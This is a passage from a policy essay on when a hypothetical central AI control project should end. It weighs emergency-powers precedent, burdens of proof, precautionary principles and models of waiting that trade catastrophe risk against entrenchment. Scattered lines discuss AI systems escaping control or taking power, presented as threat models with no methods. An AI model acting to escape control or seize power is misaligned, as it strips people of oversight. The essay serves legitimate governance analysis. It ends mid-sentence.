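The number of national emergencies in effect has grown since then. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2021) counted 38 in February 2021, and The Preamble put the number at 48 in early 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced another in August 2026, on the security of the electricity grid. In *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, Zhang (2026) reported in September that the emergency declared after the 2001 terrorist attacks had been renewed.

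The most detailed record is the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list that a law and policy institute at New York University keeps up to date. Presidents declared 65 emergencies under the Act between November 1979 and May 2020. Renewal notices show that at least 30 of them were still in force in June 2026, including 12 that were more than 20 years old. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Presidents ended many of the others, though they sometimes replaced one with another on the same subject. The list shows that Congress ended only one of the 65, the Covid-19 emergency, through a resolution that President Biden signed.

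Two entries show that the expiry date can have little effect. In 2014 President Obama cancelled the main provisions of a 2003 order protecting Iraqi assets but left the emergency itself in place, and President Trump renewed it again in May 2026. An emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed in 2018, but Trump renewed it two months late as though it had not lapsed, and it is still in force.

Letting emergency powers lapse by default works when nobody wants them any longer. Nobody appears to have ended or renewed the emergency over the 2009 influenza pandemic, so under the Act it expired after a year. But a president who wants to keep the powers only has to publish a notice and send a message to Congress. The president doesn't have to persuade an independent judge or meet a standard of proof, so the annual deadline adds paperwork but very little burden of proof.

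These emergencies are an imperfect guide to AI. Most of them support sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals. Congress often agrees with the sanctions, and they affect most American voters little, so many of these emergencies may have lasted because few people wanted them to end. Central control of AI would restrict some of the richest companies in the world, which would press hard to end it. But a project with the world's most capable AI could resist pressure much better than an office that administers sanctions.

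Emergency powers may also encourage governments to find more emergencies. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, recalls Justice Robert Jackson's warning in 1952 that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". The legal scholar Ilya Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, complains that presidents have treated these powers as blank checks. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) summarises the remedies that Somin and Joshua Braver propose, each of which would make the president persuade someone else: short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by the courts.

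### Raising the bar with each renewal

After the attacks of 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of expiry date. A president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, which would help them obtain evidence from the government. South Africa's constitution uses a simpler form of rising majority, requiring 60% of the National Assembly for every extension after the first.

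Ackerman's rule gradually moves the burden of persuasion onto those who want to continue a state of emergency. Early on, when information is scarce and the danger may be urgent, the government needs only ordinary support. Later it has to persuade many of its opponents. The table compares his rule with the National Emergencies Act for a 100-member legislative chamber in which everyone votes.

| Rule | Votes that can end the emergency |
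|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, as passed in 1976 | 51 |
| National Emergencies Act today, if the president objects | 67 |
| Ackerman's plan, first approval | 50 |
| Ackerman's plan, renewal at 60% | 41 |
| Ackerman's plan, renewal at 70% | 31 |
| Ackerman's plan, renewal at 80% | 21 |

Two months would be too short for AI, since inspectors could hardly finish one round of tests. If each period lasted two years and support among legislators stayed at 65%, central control would survive the first renewal but end after four years, when the requirement rose to 70%, even if the danger had grown. Ackerman designed his plan for terrorist attacks, after which the sense of emergency usually fades, whereas AI may become more dangerous as algorithms improve. A blocking minority of 21% might also include legislators who depended on AI companies for money. The rising majority protects well against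 entrenchment, but it depends on how much time has passed and not directly on the risk.

Expiry can also depend on something that outsiders can easily check. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one AI company stops training more capable models and starts again if others do not stop too. The default is therefore to restart, and nobody has to prove that AI is safe before the company does so. A treaty could similarly lapse if a major power left it, but that would show only that the treaty had stopped working, and the danger might be greater than before.

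### Penalties for withholding evidence

A duty to produce evidence needs a penalty behind it. Courts often draw an adverse inference, which means they assume that the evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case. In an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to set damages as if they were of the finest quality.

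Suppose the council sees a 10% chance that AI has become safe enough for control to end, and the project then refuses to release a set of safety tests. The council believes that the project would hide the tests 80% of the time if AI were safe enough, to keep its powers, and 20% of the time if AI were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that AI is safe enough rises to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. The refusal is evidence that AI is safe enough, but there is still a 69% chance that ending control would be premature.

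The council would therefore be reckless to end control as a punishment. The goldsmith's silence hurt only himself, but everyone would be harmed if the council wrongly presumed that AI was safe. Concealment can also have causes unrelated to the question. Governments wrongly took Iraq's failure to account for its old weapons as a sign that it still had them. The project might also have a legitimate reason to withhold its tests, if they explained how to make a biological weapon, and cleared inspectors could then examine them in private.

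The council could punish the project without risking public safety by dismissing the managers, moving the models to another organisation, or giving outside inspectors permanent access. It could also apply the adverse inference to a narrower question, such as whether the project had exceeded its powers. If it wrongly inferred that the project had, some officials would lose their jobs unfairly, but nobody would be exposed to a dangerous AI.

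### Dividing the burden question by question

The declaration in the example depends on several questions, and the burden of proof need not fall on the same side for all of them. The project knows most about its own systems, so it could have to prove that they are secure and that it has kept within its powers. It could also have to prove that lighter rules would not achieve the same result, since it is asking to restrict everyone else. The applicants could have to persuade the council that the world can withstand unsupervised developers, because a mistake on that question could be fatal. The project would have to produce its evidence on every question.

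Dividing the burden this way can change the outcome a great deal. Suppose control will end only if the council decides two questions in the applicants' favour: whether a reliable safety method exists, and whether the world's defences are good enough. For each question, an inquiry has a 30% chance of proving the answer is yes, a 20% chance of proving it is no, and a 50% chance of proving neither, and the two results are independent. If the applicants bear both burdens, the chance that control ends is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the project has to prove that no reliable safety method exists and the applicants have to prove that the defences are good enough, the chance is 24% (0.8 × 0.3). If the project bears both burdens, it is 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

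Drafting the questions could help a side as much as winning the argument over the evidence. The project would try to classify every uncertainty as a question about the world's defences, while the applicants would try to classify it as one about the project's own systems. To prevent this, the founding document would have to list the questions and assign the burden of proof for each before anyone knew which answers would be hard to prove.

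The answers could also justify ending some controls and keeping others. Licensing of small models could end if the project could not show why it was needed, while unsupervised training of the largest models could remain restricted if the applicants could not show that the world was ready for it.

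## Precaution against catastrophe and precaution against permanent rule

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a danger before anyone has proved it is real. It comes mainly from environmental policy, where governments had often allowed a substance until scientists proved it harmful. With asbestos, the proof came too late for many people. Supporters and opponents of central control can both appeal to the principle, because nobody can prove in advance that unsupervised AI would cause a catastrophe or that a temporary project would make itself permanent.

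### Versions of the principle

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, set out in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A council that followed this rule could not end central control merely because no one had proved AI dangerous, or refuse to limit the project's powers merely because no one had proved that the managers would abuse them. The rule does not determine how long control should last.

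About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on a strong version of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread Statement, in 1998. It requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that the activity is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the proof must meet some threshold short of absolute certainty. As with affirmative safety, the applicants would have to prove that unsupervised development was safe, and the project would have to prove that its own monopoly was safe.

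A version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes uses the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule ignores how likely each outcome is, so it can lead to absurd choices. Suppose one option is worth 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another is worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option, even if good conditions are 99% likely.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

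- Nobody can estimate the likelihoods reliably.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic. According to Hopster, all scholars of the principle seem to agree on this point, whatever else they dispute.

The decision to keep central control meets some of these conditions, because nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well and extinction is unacceptable. But if AI could cure major diseases, people would care a great deal about the gains they gave up. Dan Hendrycks's proposed pause might preserve some of those gains, since Constantin reports that it would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

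A bigger problem is that continued control does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, because it could end in permanent tyranny or in a catastrophe caused by the project's own systems. Gardiner's rule would clearly support continued control only if other safeguards had practically ruled out both outcomes.

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, makes a related criticism in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Gardiner's conditions make the choice so easy that many rival rules favor the same option as maximin whenever the conditions hold. The conditions therefore give little guidance for cases where they don't hold, and the rules can then favor different options, as the invented values in this table show.

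| Decision | AI is still too dangerous, and the project would give up power later | AI is safe enough, and the project would never give up power |
|---|---|---|
| End control | −100 (extinction) | 20 (people gain the benefits of AI) |
| Continue control | 0 | −90 (permanent tyranny) |

Maximin favours continuing control, because −90 is better than −100. If tyranny were valued at −110, maximin would favour ending control. Some writers prefer minimax regret, which compares each outcome with the best that was possible in the same circumstances. With the values in the table, ending control could fall short of the best outcome by as much as 100, while continuing it could fall short by as much as 110, because people would suffer the tyranny and also miss the benefits. Minimax regret therefore favours ending control. Neither rule accounts for probability, so small changes in how bad people think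 tyranny is can reverse the decision.

### When every option is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Regulating, doing nothing and every step in between create risks, so the principle forbids them all. For example, the council could not end central control, because that might lead to extinction, or continue it, because that might lead to permanent tyranny. It could not loosen control gradually either, because that would carry some risk of both.

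Sunstein thinks that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and miss others. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal value, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. After five years of central control, many people would probably see ending it as the risky step and delayed medicines as a missed gain. In a country that had recently overthrown a dictator, people might be more afraid of the project.

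One defence of the precautionary principle is that it applies only to the danger under discussion. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection during surgery need not consider the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this defence because he sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm. By the same reasoning, a council set up to deal with AI safety would also have to consider the risk of tyranny.

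Steel replies to Sunstein that precaution must be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency rules out a precaution if the version of the principle that justifies it would also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the least costly of the precautions that remain. Steel illustrates consistency with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend a pre-emptive war there, the principle could not justify one.

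The council would have to decide how much evidence of a danger should trigger a precaution. If a mere possibility of irreversible catastrophe were enough, the rule would contradict itself by forbidding both ending and continuing control. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Steel's method as choosing the least demanding standard of evidence that avoids such contradictions.

If the council asked for real incidents that resembled the early stages of each catastrophe, the attack on Hugging Face would count as evidence for loss of control and America's decades-old emergencies as evidence for entrenchment, so the contradiction would remain. To remove it, the council would need a standard that only one of the dangers met, and people would disagree about which one.

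Steel's requirements are more useful for choosing between forms of control. A rule that justified a single project with no outside check might also forbid it. A limit on the largest training runs, enforced by several bodies that owned no models, would carry less risk of tyranny and might meet the requirements. The council might therefore have to redesign central control before deciding whether to end it.

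The philosopher Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's book, complains that Steel does not make clear what "catastrophic" means or how to compare different kinds of catastrophe. The gap is serious here because, if extinction and permanent tyranny both count as catastrophes, consistency gives no reason to fear one more than the other.

### Constitutional precautions and their risks

People who write constitutions have long taken precautions against abuse of power. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, cites David Hume's advice to design a government as though every official were a knave. A pamphleteer who opposed the American constitution under the name Brutus went further, arguing that people should never give their rulers a power that could injure them, apparently no matter how unlikely the injury. By that standard, nobody should set up a central AI project, and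 anyone who found one already running should end it.

Vermeule argues in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that such precautions create risks of their own. One of his main examples is a proposed ban on standing armies in peacetime, whose supporters feared that a despot would turn an army against the people. Alexander Hamilton replied that the ban would invite foreign invasion and that governments would ignore it in an emergency, as Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had shown by raising troops against insurrections. He also warned that if fear of a national army stopped the states from uniting, they would become rivals, each with its own army, which would threaten liberty even more.

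A fixed expiry date for central control faces similar objections. Frightened legislators might keep renewing the control, or the control might lapse while AI was still dangerous. If a disaster followed, the public might demand a new project with more power and no expiry date.

Vermeule finds a comparable flaw in Ackerman's plan to require a larger majority each time legislators renew emergency powers. Legislators who know the powers will become harder to renew may grant them more freely at first. If central control worked the same way, Ackerman's rule could lead legislators to approve a project they would otherwise have rejected.

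Vermeule concludes that people designing a constitution should weigh all the risks together, without a general presumption in favour of precaution. He admits that some of the evidence that precautions backfire is uncertain. He does not claim that Hamilton was right about the ban on standing armies, though he notes that even without one, the country had no regular standing army until after the Civil War.

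His argument is weaker for AI in one respect. Critics of constitutional precautions sometimes prefer to deal with abuses after they happen. The American Congress can stop paying an army, because the constitution limits its funding to two years at a time. But a project whose AI could do the work of soldiers and officials might not need the legislature's money or anyone's obedience. Precautions against its power would have to take effect before it reached that point.

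### How restraint can concentrate power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports slowing AI development when safety requires it. In a 2026 essay, he guesses that a well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years. Of the ways restraint could do more harm than good, he worries most that it might concentrate power. He thinks this danger is greatest when restraint moves development into a single project or relies on one state with overwhelming military superiority to enforce the rules.

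Restraint within one country does not have to concentrate power in this way. America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers continue to compete. But Carlsmith sees no neutral body that could do this job between rival states. If an American company wanted an international body to approve its next model, the inspectors would have to study the company's methods, and the United States would expect any Chinese inspectors to pass them on to China.

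The two countries could solve this by sharing all their research, but they would then be close to running a single project. Or one country could impose limits on the other and approve its own models. Both solutions concentrate power, and both result from green-lighting, which means approving the next step of development once it meets a safety standard.

A treaty that only halts development avoids this problem, because nobody has to approve anything. But it provides no procedure for restarting development, and enforcing the halt could require a lot of surveillance. Governments can find large data centres fairly easily, whereas research into better algorithms is much easier to hide. Carlsmith thinks the monitoring needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing such research would be much more frightening than tracking chips.

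Uncontrolled development could also lead to tyranny. Carlsmith points out that it might give one company or government too much power, and that a slower pace could give societies time to build better checks. Since the project's own systems might also escape, the council would risk both extinction and tyranny whatever it decided. Extinction would probably be more likely if it ended control early, and tyranny more likely if it kept a single project for a long time.

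### Which loss is worse, and which is likelier

For people alive today, extinction would almost certainly be worse than tyranny. It would kill all of them, and most people who live under dictatorships still want to live.

The comparison is harder if future generations count. A permanent tyranny could rule over far more people than are alive now. If most of their lives were worth living, that future might still be much better than extinction. If the rulers used AI to keep billions of people in misery, it could be worse than extinction. Someone might also think that survival loses most of its value if people can never again choose how to live.

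Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and doubts that anyone can safely ignore the risk of permanent authoritarianism, but he does not rank that risk against extinction. The ranking depends on contested values, so better evidence about AI would not settle it.

Loss of control might not cause extinction. If AI systems took power and left people alive, that would also be a form of permanent rule. Whether it was worse than a human tyranny would depend partly on how the AIs treated people.

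It is also unclear whether extinction or permanent tyranny is more likely. No technology has wiped out humanity, and no government has ruled the whole world. Governments have often kept temporary powers for too long, but past dictatorships have fallen to revolts, foreign enemies and succession struggles. Advanced AI might protect a regime from all of these, but there is no historical record of that. Any estimate of how likely permanent tyranny is would therefore rest on predictions about AI, as estimates of extinction do.

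A comparison between forms of control is easier to defend. A single project with the best AI and no rivals could entrench itself more easily than a treaty body whose members kept their own armies and could withdraw. Carlsmith observes that technical research rarely goes backwards during a pause, while concentration of power can easily get worse. If safety research goes well, ending control should become less dangerous over the years, but the danger of entrenchment may rise.

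### Whether either loss could be reversed

In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) distinguishes two ways something can be irreversible: it can take away future choices, or it can destroy something unique. Extinction would do both, and entrenchment would at least take away future choices. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he warns that sometimes every option risks irreversible harm.

Extinction would certainly be permanent, whereas a tyranny that seemed permanent might eventually fall. This difference is a reason to be more careful about ending control than about continuing it, but a weaker reason than it may seem. Manson asks how long recovery must take before damage counts as irreversible, and a tyranny that lasted 200 years would be permanent for everyone who lived and died under it.

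People who oppose ending control may also argue that no one can bring AI capability back under control once it has spread. This is largely true of information. If the project published its models, people would copy them, and no government could find every copy. Published algorithms would be just as hard to recall.

Equipment is easier to bring back under control. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. Governments could similarly close or supervise large data centres, so they could probably restrict the biggest training runs again if lifting controls proved to be a mistake.

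They might not have long to do it, because algorithms would keep improving. Carlsmith calculates from recent trends that someone with 1% of a leading project's computing power could match its present systems in about four and a half years. Continued control would not prevent this unless it also slowed research into algorithms. The council could make its decision easier to reverse by ending the project's monopoly without publishing its models, and by keeping the register of chips.

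### What waiting can achieve

If a harm may be irreversible, it can be worth accepting some drawbacks to postpone a decision. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. For central control, the drawbacks would include delayed medicines and a greater risk of entrenchment. Accepting them would make sense only if researchers learned something useful and the council could still end control afterwards.

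A single project would give safety researchers more advanced systems to study than a strict halt would. But it is also more likely to entrench itself, which could leave people less able to act on what they learn about AI.

Carlsmith considers how long restraint would be worthwhile if it worked perfectly and had no harmful side effects. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other threats during the wait, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove that risk entirely, another year of waiting would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades.

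The risk of entrenchment could greatly increase how fast safety research must progress to justify continued control. Suppose entrenchment had a 2% chance of happening each year and was as bad as extinction. Research would then have to reduce the risk from AI by about 2.1 percentage points a year. At that pace, a 20% risk would fall to zero within about nine and a half years. If entrenchment were only a tenth as bad as extinction, the required reduction would be just 0.3 points a year, which research could sustain for up to 67 years.

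## How sure to be before ending control

The council will never be certain that AI has become safe, so it has to choose how much doubt to accept. That choice depends on how bad it would be to end control too early compared with too late, and on how much the council could gain by waiting.

### If the council could decide only once

Let p be the probability that the danger remains, meaning that a catastrophe would follow if control ended. Let L be the loss from ending control too early and K the loss from ending it too late, measured in the same units. If the council ends control, it loses L only if the danger remains, so its expected loss is p × L. If it continues control, it loses K only if the danger has passed, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × K. Ending control is better when p × L is less than (1 − p) × K, that is, when p < K/(K + L).

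Only the ratio of the two losses matters, as the table shows.

| Loss from a premature end, compared with a late end | End control if the chance of danger is below | Chance of safety the applicants must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times as large | about 9% | about 91% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 99% |
| 999 times as large | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Legal standards of proof follow roughly the same logic. In most civil cases, the claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, which makes sense if a mistake in either direction does equal harm. For criminal trials, the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only if the chance of guilt is above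 91%. Judges usually refuse to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but those who do often choose about 90%. Clear and convincing evidence, the American standard for committing a psychiatric patient, lies between the civil and criminal standards. If it means 75%, it implies that wrongly committing someone is three times as bad as wrongly failing to commit them.

The applicants' ceiling of 1 in 1,000 over ten years is much stricter than any of these. It works out to about 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as HSE's upper limit on the risk of death for a member of the public. Under the one-time rule, the ceiling makes sense only if a premature end is 999 times as bad as a late one. That may be reasonable if a late end means a few years without better medicines, but if control might never end, the loss from a late end, K, is far larger. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence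 would be worse than a moderate existential risk, which would bring the two losses much closer together. People who disagree about whether extinction and permanent tyranny are comparable will also disagree about the ratio.

The council should weight each possible level of risk by how likely it thinks that level is, then compare the average with the ceiling. It should not apply a legal standard of proof as well. Suppose the council is 60% sure that the risk is 1 in 2,000, but thinks there is a 40% chance that it is 1 in 20. The applicants have then shown that the risk is probably below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, which would be enough in a civil case. Yet the average risk is 0.6 × 0.05% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 2%, which is 20 times the ceiling.

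### Whether to wait another year

In practice, the council could refuse an application and consider another a year later. The one-time rule works badly here because it assumes that continuing control avoids the danger, when another year may only postpone it. Suppose research has stalled, the risk is stuck at 1%, and a needless year of control is 0.5% as bad as a catastrophe. Under the rule, the council would end control only if the risk were below about 0.5%, so it would renew control every year forever without reducing the risk.

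A better rule is that the council should wait another year only if waiting would lower the risk of catastrophe by more than it would add in entrenchment and other risks. Those other risks include an escape by one of the project's own systems, and disasters such as pandemics that safe AI could have prevented. The council should give more weight to worse outcomes.

In the example application, suppose the council estimates that the risk would be 10% if control ended immediately, a hundred times the applicants' figure. Safety research removes about 26% of the remaining risk each year, so after t more years the risk is 10% × e^(−0.3t). Entrenchment has a 0.5% chance each year, and the council considers it exactly as bad as an AI catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the other risks for simplicity.

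At any moment, the risk is falling at 0.3 times its current level per year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is falling by more than 0.5 percentage points a year, which is true while it is above 0.5%/0.3, or about 1.7%. The risk reaches that level after about 6 years, and control should end then.

| Years waited | Catastrophe risk if control then ends | Chance of entrenchment while waiting | Chance of either |
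|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 15.4 | 0.1% | 7.4% | 7.5% |

Meeting the applicants' own ceiling of 0.1% would take about 15.4 years. If the project had not entrenched itself by year six, waiting the extra 9.4 years would add an entrenchment risk of about 4.6% and lower the catastrophe risk by only about 1.6 percentage points. If entrenchment and catastrophe are equally bad, the stricter standard would therefore make the world less safe overall.

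If catastrophe counts ten times as heavily as entrenchment, the council should wait until the risk of catastrophe is about 0.17%, which takes about 13.6 years. If catastrophe counts about 17 times as heavily, the council should wait until the risk is 0.1%. That ratio is far below the 999 that the one-time rule required, because in this example AI gets steadily safer during the wait and waiting adds fairly little risk of entrenchment.

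The answer also depends on the other assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one number in the example.

| Change | Years until control should end | Remaining catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Risk starts at 50% | 11.3 | 1.7% |
| Safety research works half as fast | 7.3 | 3.3% |
| Safety research works twice as fast | 4.1 | 0.8% |
| Entrenchment risk is 0.1% a year | 11.3 | 0.3% |
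| Entrenchment risk is 2% a year | 1.4 | 6.7% |

A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the level of risk at which control should end. Slower research raises that level, because each extra year reduces the risk by less. The entrenchment risk matters most, and nobody has measured it. The project would have a motive to call it negligible, while the applicants would have a motive to exaggerate it. The council could try to reduce it, for instance by moving the models to an organisation that is easier to dissolve. In the example, cutting it from 0.5% to 0.1% a year would justify more than five extra years of safety research.

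Looking only one year ahead can mislead the council. Suppose research will not reduce a 10% risk of catastrophe for two years, then will halve it in the third. Waiting three years would add about 1.5 percentage points of entrenchment risk and remove 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk. A council that considered only the first year would end control immediately.

The rule also gives no value to the years people live while they wait. If research stopped permanently with the risk at 10%, the rule would end control immediately, because the risk of entrenchment would eventually exceed 10%. But that would take about 21 years, and many people would rather have those years than face a 10% chance of dying now. The council might also reasonably hope that research would start making progress again.

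### If only people alive today count

The harm of delay in the example is mainly the risk of entrenchment. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead counts the people who die waiting for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, so he compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

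His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy after it is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

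Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time and that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an optimal wait of about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. If research halves the risk each year, the waits are 2.6 and 3.9 years. If research is very slow, launching immediately can be best because waiting reduces the risk so little. Under Bostrom's formula, control in the example application would end after about one year, with a 7.5% risk remaining.

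The waits usually stay short in more elaborate versions of the model. When Bostrom assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good and gives less weight to later years, the eight-month wait disappears. When he assumes that safety research speeds up once the strongest system exists, he often gets a pause of a few months or years at that point. With repeated safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a date in advance.

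These conclusions depend on counting only people alive now. For them, dying in an AI catastrophe is similar to dying of old age, only sooner. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, which slower medical progress would not do. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. He notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best if they reduced existential risk, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A council that cared about the distant future could not use his dates, though one that answered only to living voters might find them harder to dismiss.

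Even people alive today have different interests. Old and sick people gain most from an early launch, while young and healthy people have more time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom describes how this could produce endless delay. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, their successors may have the same reasons to wait again when the date arrives. He considers this most worrying under a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing, and central control could take either form.

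### The case against very high standards

Carlsmith agrees with Bostrom that waiting has a downside, but calls leaving out future people a "morally glaring omission". He also disputes Bostrom's death rate. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, less than a third of Bostrom's figure. With Carlsmith's rate, Bostrom's formula would end control in the example after about five years instead of one.

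Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out why the two figures differ, but part of the reason is how Bostrom models ageing. Real death rates are low for most people now and will rise as they grow old. Bostrom replaces them with a constant rate that gives the right average lifespan but too many deaths in the early years. Over a ten-year wait, about 22% of people would die at Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year, compared with about 7% at Carlsmith's 0.75%, or somewhat more once ageing is included. Carlsmith's figure is therefore the better guide to a short wait.

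Carlsmith's threshold for worthwhile delay, 0.1 percentage points a year, accounted only for other existential catastrophes. When he also counts ordinary deaths, he puts the threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight present and future people get.

Carlsmith's argument also counts against some supporters of restraint, who sometimes write as if delay were worthwhile even when the risk from AI is 1% or less, without asking how fast that risk is falling. Some would lift restrictions only after a formal proof of safety or near-complete agreement that further development is safe. Carlsmith thinks such high absolute standards can mislead people, because the world remains exposed to other dangers while it tries to meet them. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, those dangers may grow during the wait.

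This objection is strong against requiring proof, which might never arrive, but weaker against a low numerical ceiling. If the only harm from waiting in the example were Carlsmith's 0.1% a year, the council would wait 11.3 years and end control at a risk of about 0.3%, only about three times the applicants' ceiling. A much higher threshold makes sense only if delay does more harm, for example because it carries a serious chance of entrenchment or because the council gives great weight to people who would die in the meantime.

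A fixed ceiling is also harder to manipulate. Under Carlsmith's approach, the council would have to estimate not only how dangerous AI was now, but how much safer it would become in the next year. The project would probably supply most of that forecast, and it could always promise that a breakthrough was close. Carlsmith would keep safety standards in place at each new level of capability, but adjust them if, for example, unapproved developers were catching up. That might be wise, but it would give whoever adjusted them a lot of discretion.

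### How long "very small" would take

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much safety a given delay would produce. Amodei argued in September that pausing AI made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about serious misbehaviour from such weak models. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

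Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He expects that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He infers that Amodei believes slowing down within the United States would be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei does not explicitly say so.

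In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Amodei as believing that excellent engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He complains that Amodei mostly asserts this without arguing for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social ones, but this does not show that they would work on superintelligence.

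Amodei and Lifland may disagree partly because they use different words. In the example, two years of research would cut the risk from 10% to 5.5%, which many people would call a great reduction. At the same rate, the risk would take 15.4 years in total to reach 0.1%, so Amodei could be right about "greatly reduce" and Lifland right about "very small". To reach 0.1% in two years, research would have to remove 90% of the remaining risk each year.

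The remaining disagreement is about how productive safety research is, but pessimism about research would not by itself justify a long delay. If research removed only about a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the waiting rule would end control after about seven years with a 5% risk remaining, because further progress would be too slow to justify the risk of entrenchment. Reaching 0.1% would take about 46 years. To justify waiting that long, someone would have to consider catastrophe about 50 times as bad as entrenchment, or think the chance of entrenchment was much lower than 0.5% a year. Lifland could defend a long delay on either ground.

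### Promising both a risk limit and a deadline

Gan asks what a regulator can promise before anyone knows how productive safety research is. His model has one AI company, which divides its computing power among serving customers, developing stronger AI and doing safety research. The regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard of losing control of AI below a ceiling. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival overtake the company.

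The regulator can guarantee both promises only if it can rule out very unproductive safety research. Safety research has to halve the hazard of the last and most dangerous system about 5.8 times to keep it under the ceiling. In Gan's main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario (17.2/30), it could not finish in time, whatever the regulator did.

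Even 57% might not be enough, because the company also needs computing power to develop the new systems. Gan therefore works out a plan that would succeed at 69% or more. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research.

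At the 69% minimum, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the main scenario at full speed. Customers receive no service for the whole 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 18 months, the 75% risk and a 40% risk under regulation. He sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would produce the drop from 75% to 40%. The numbers therefore show what those judgements imply, and they are not independent evidence about AI. He also assumes that:

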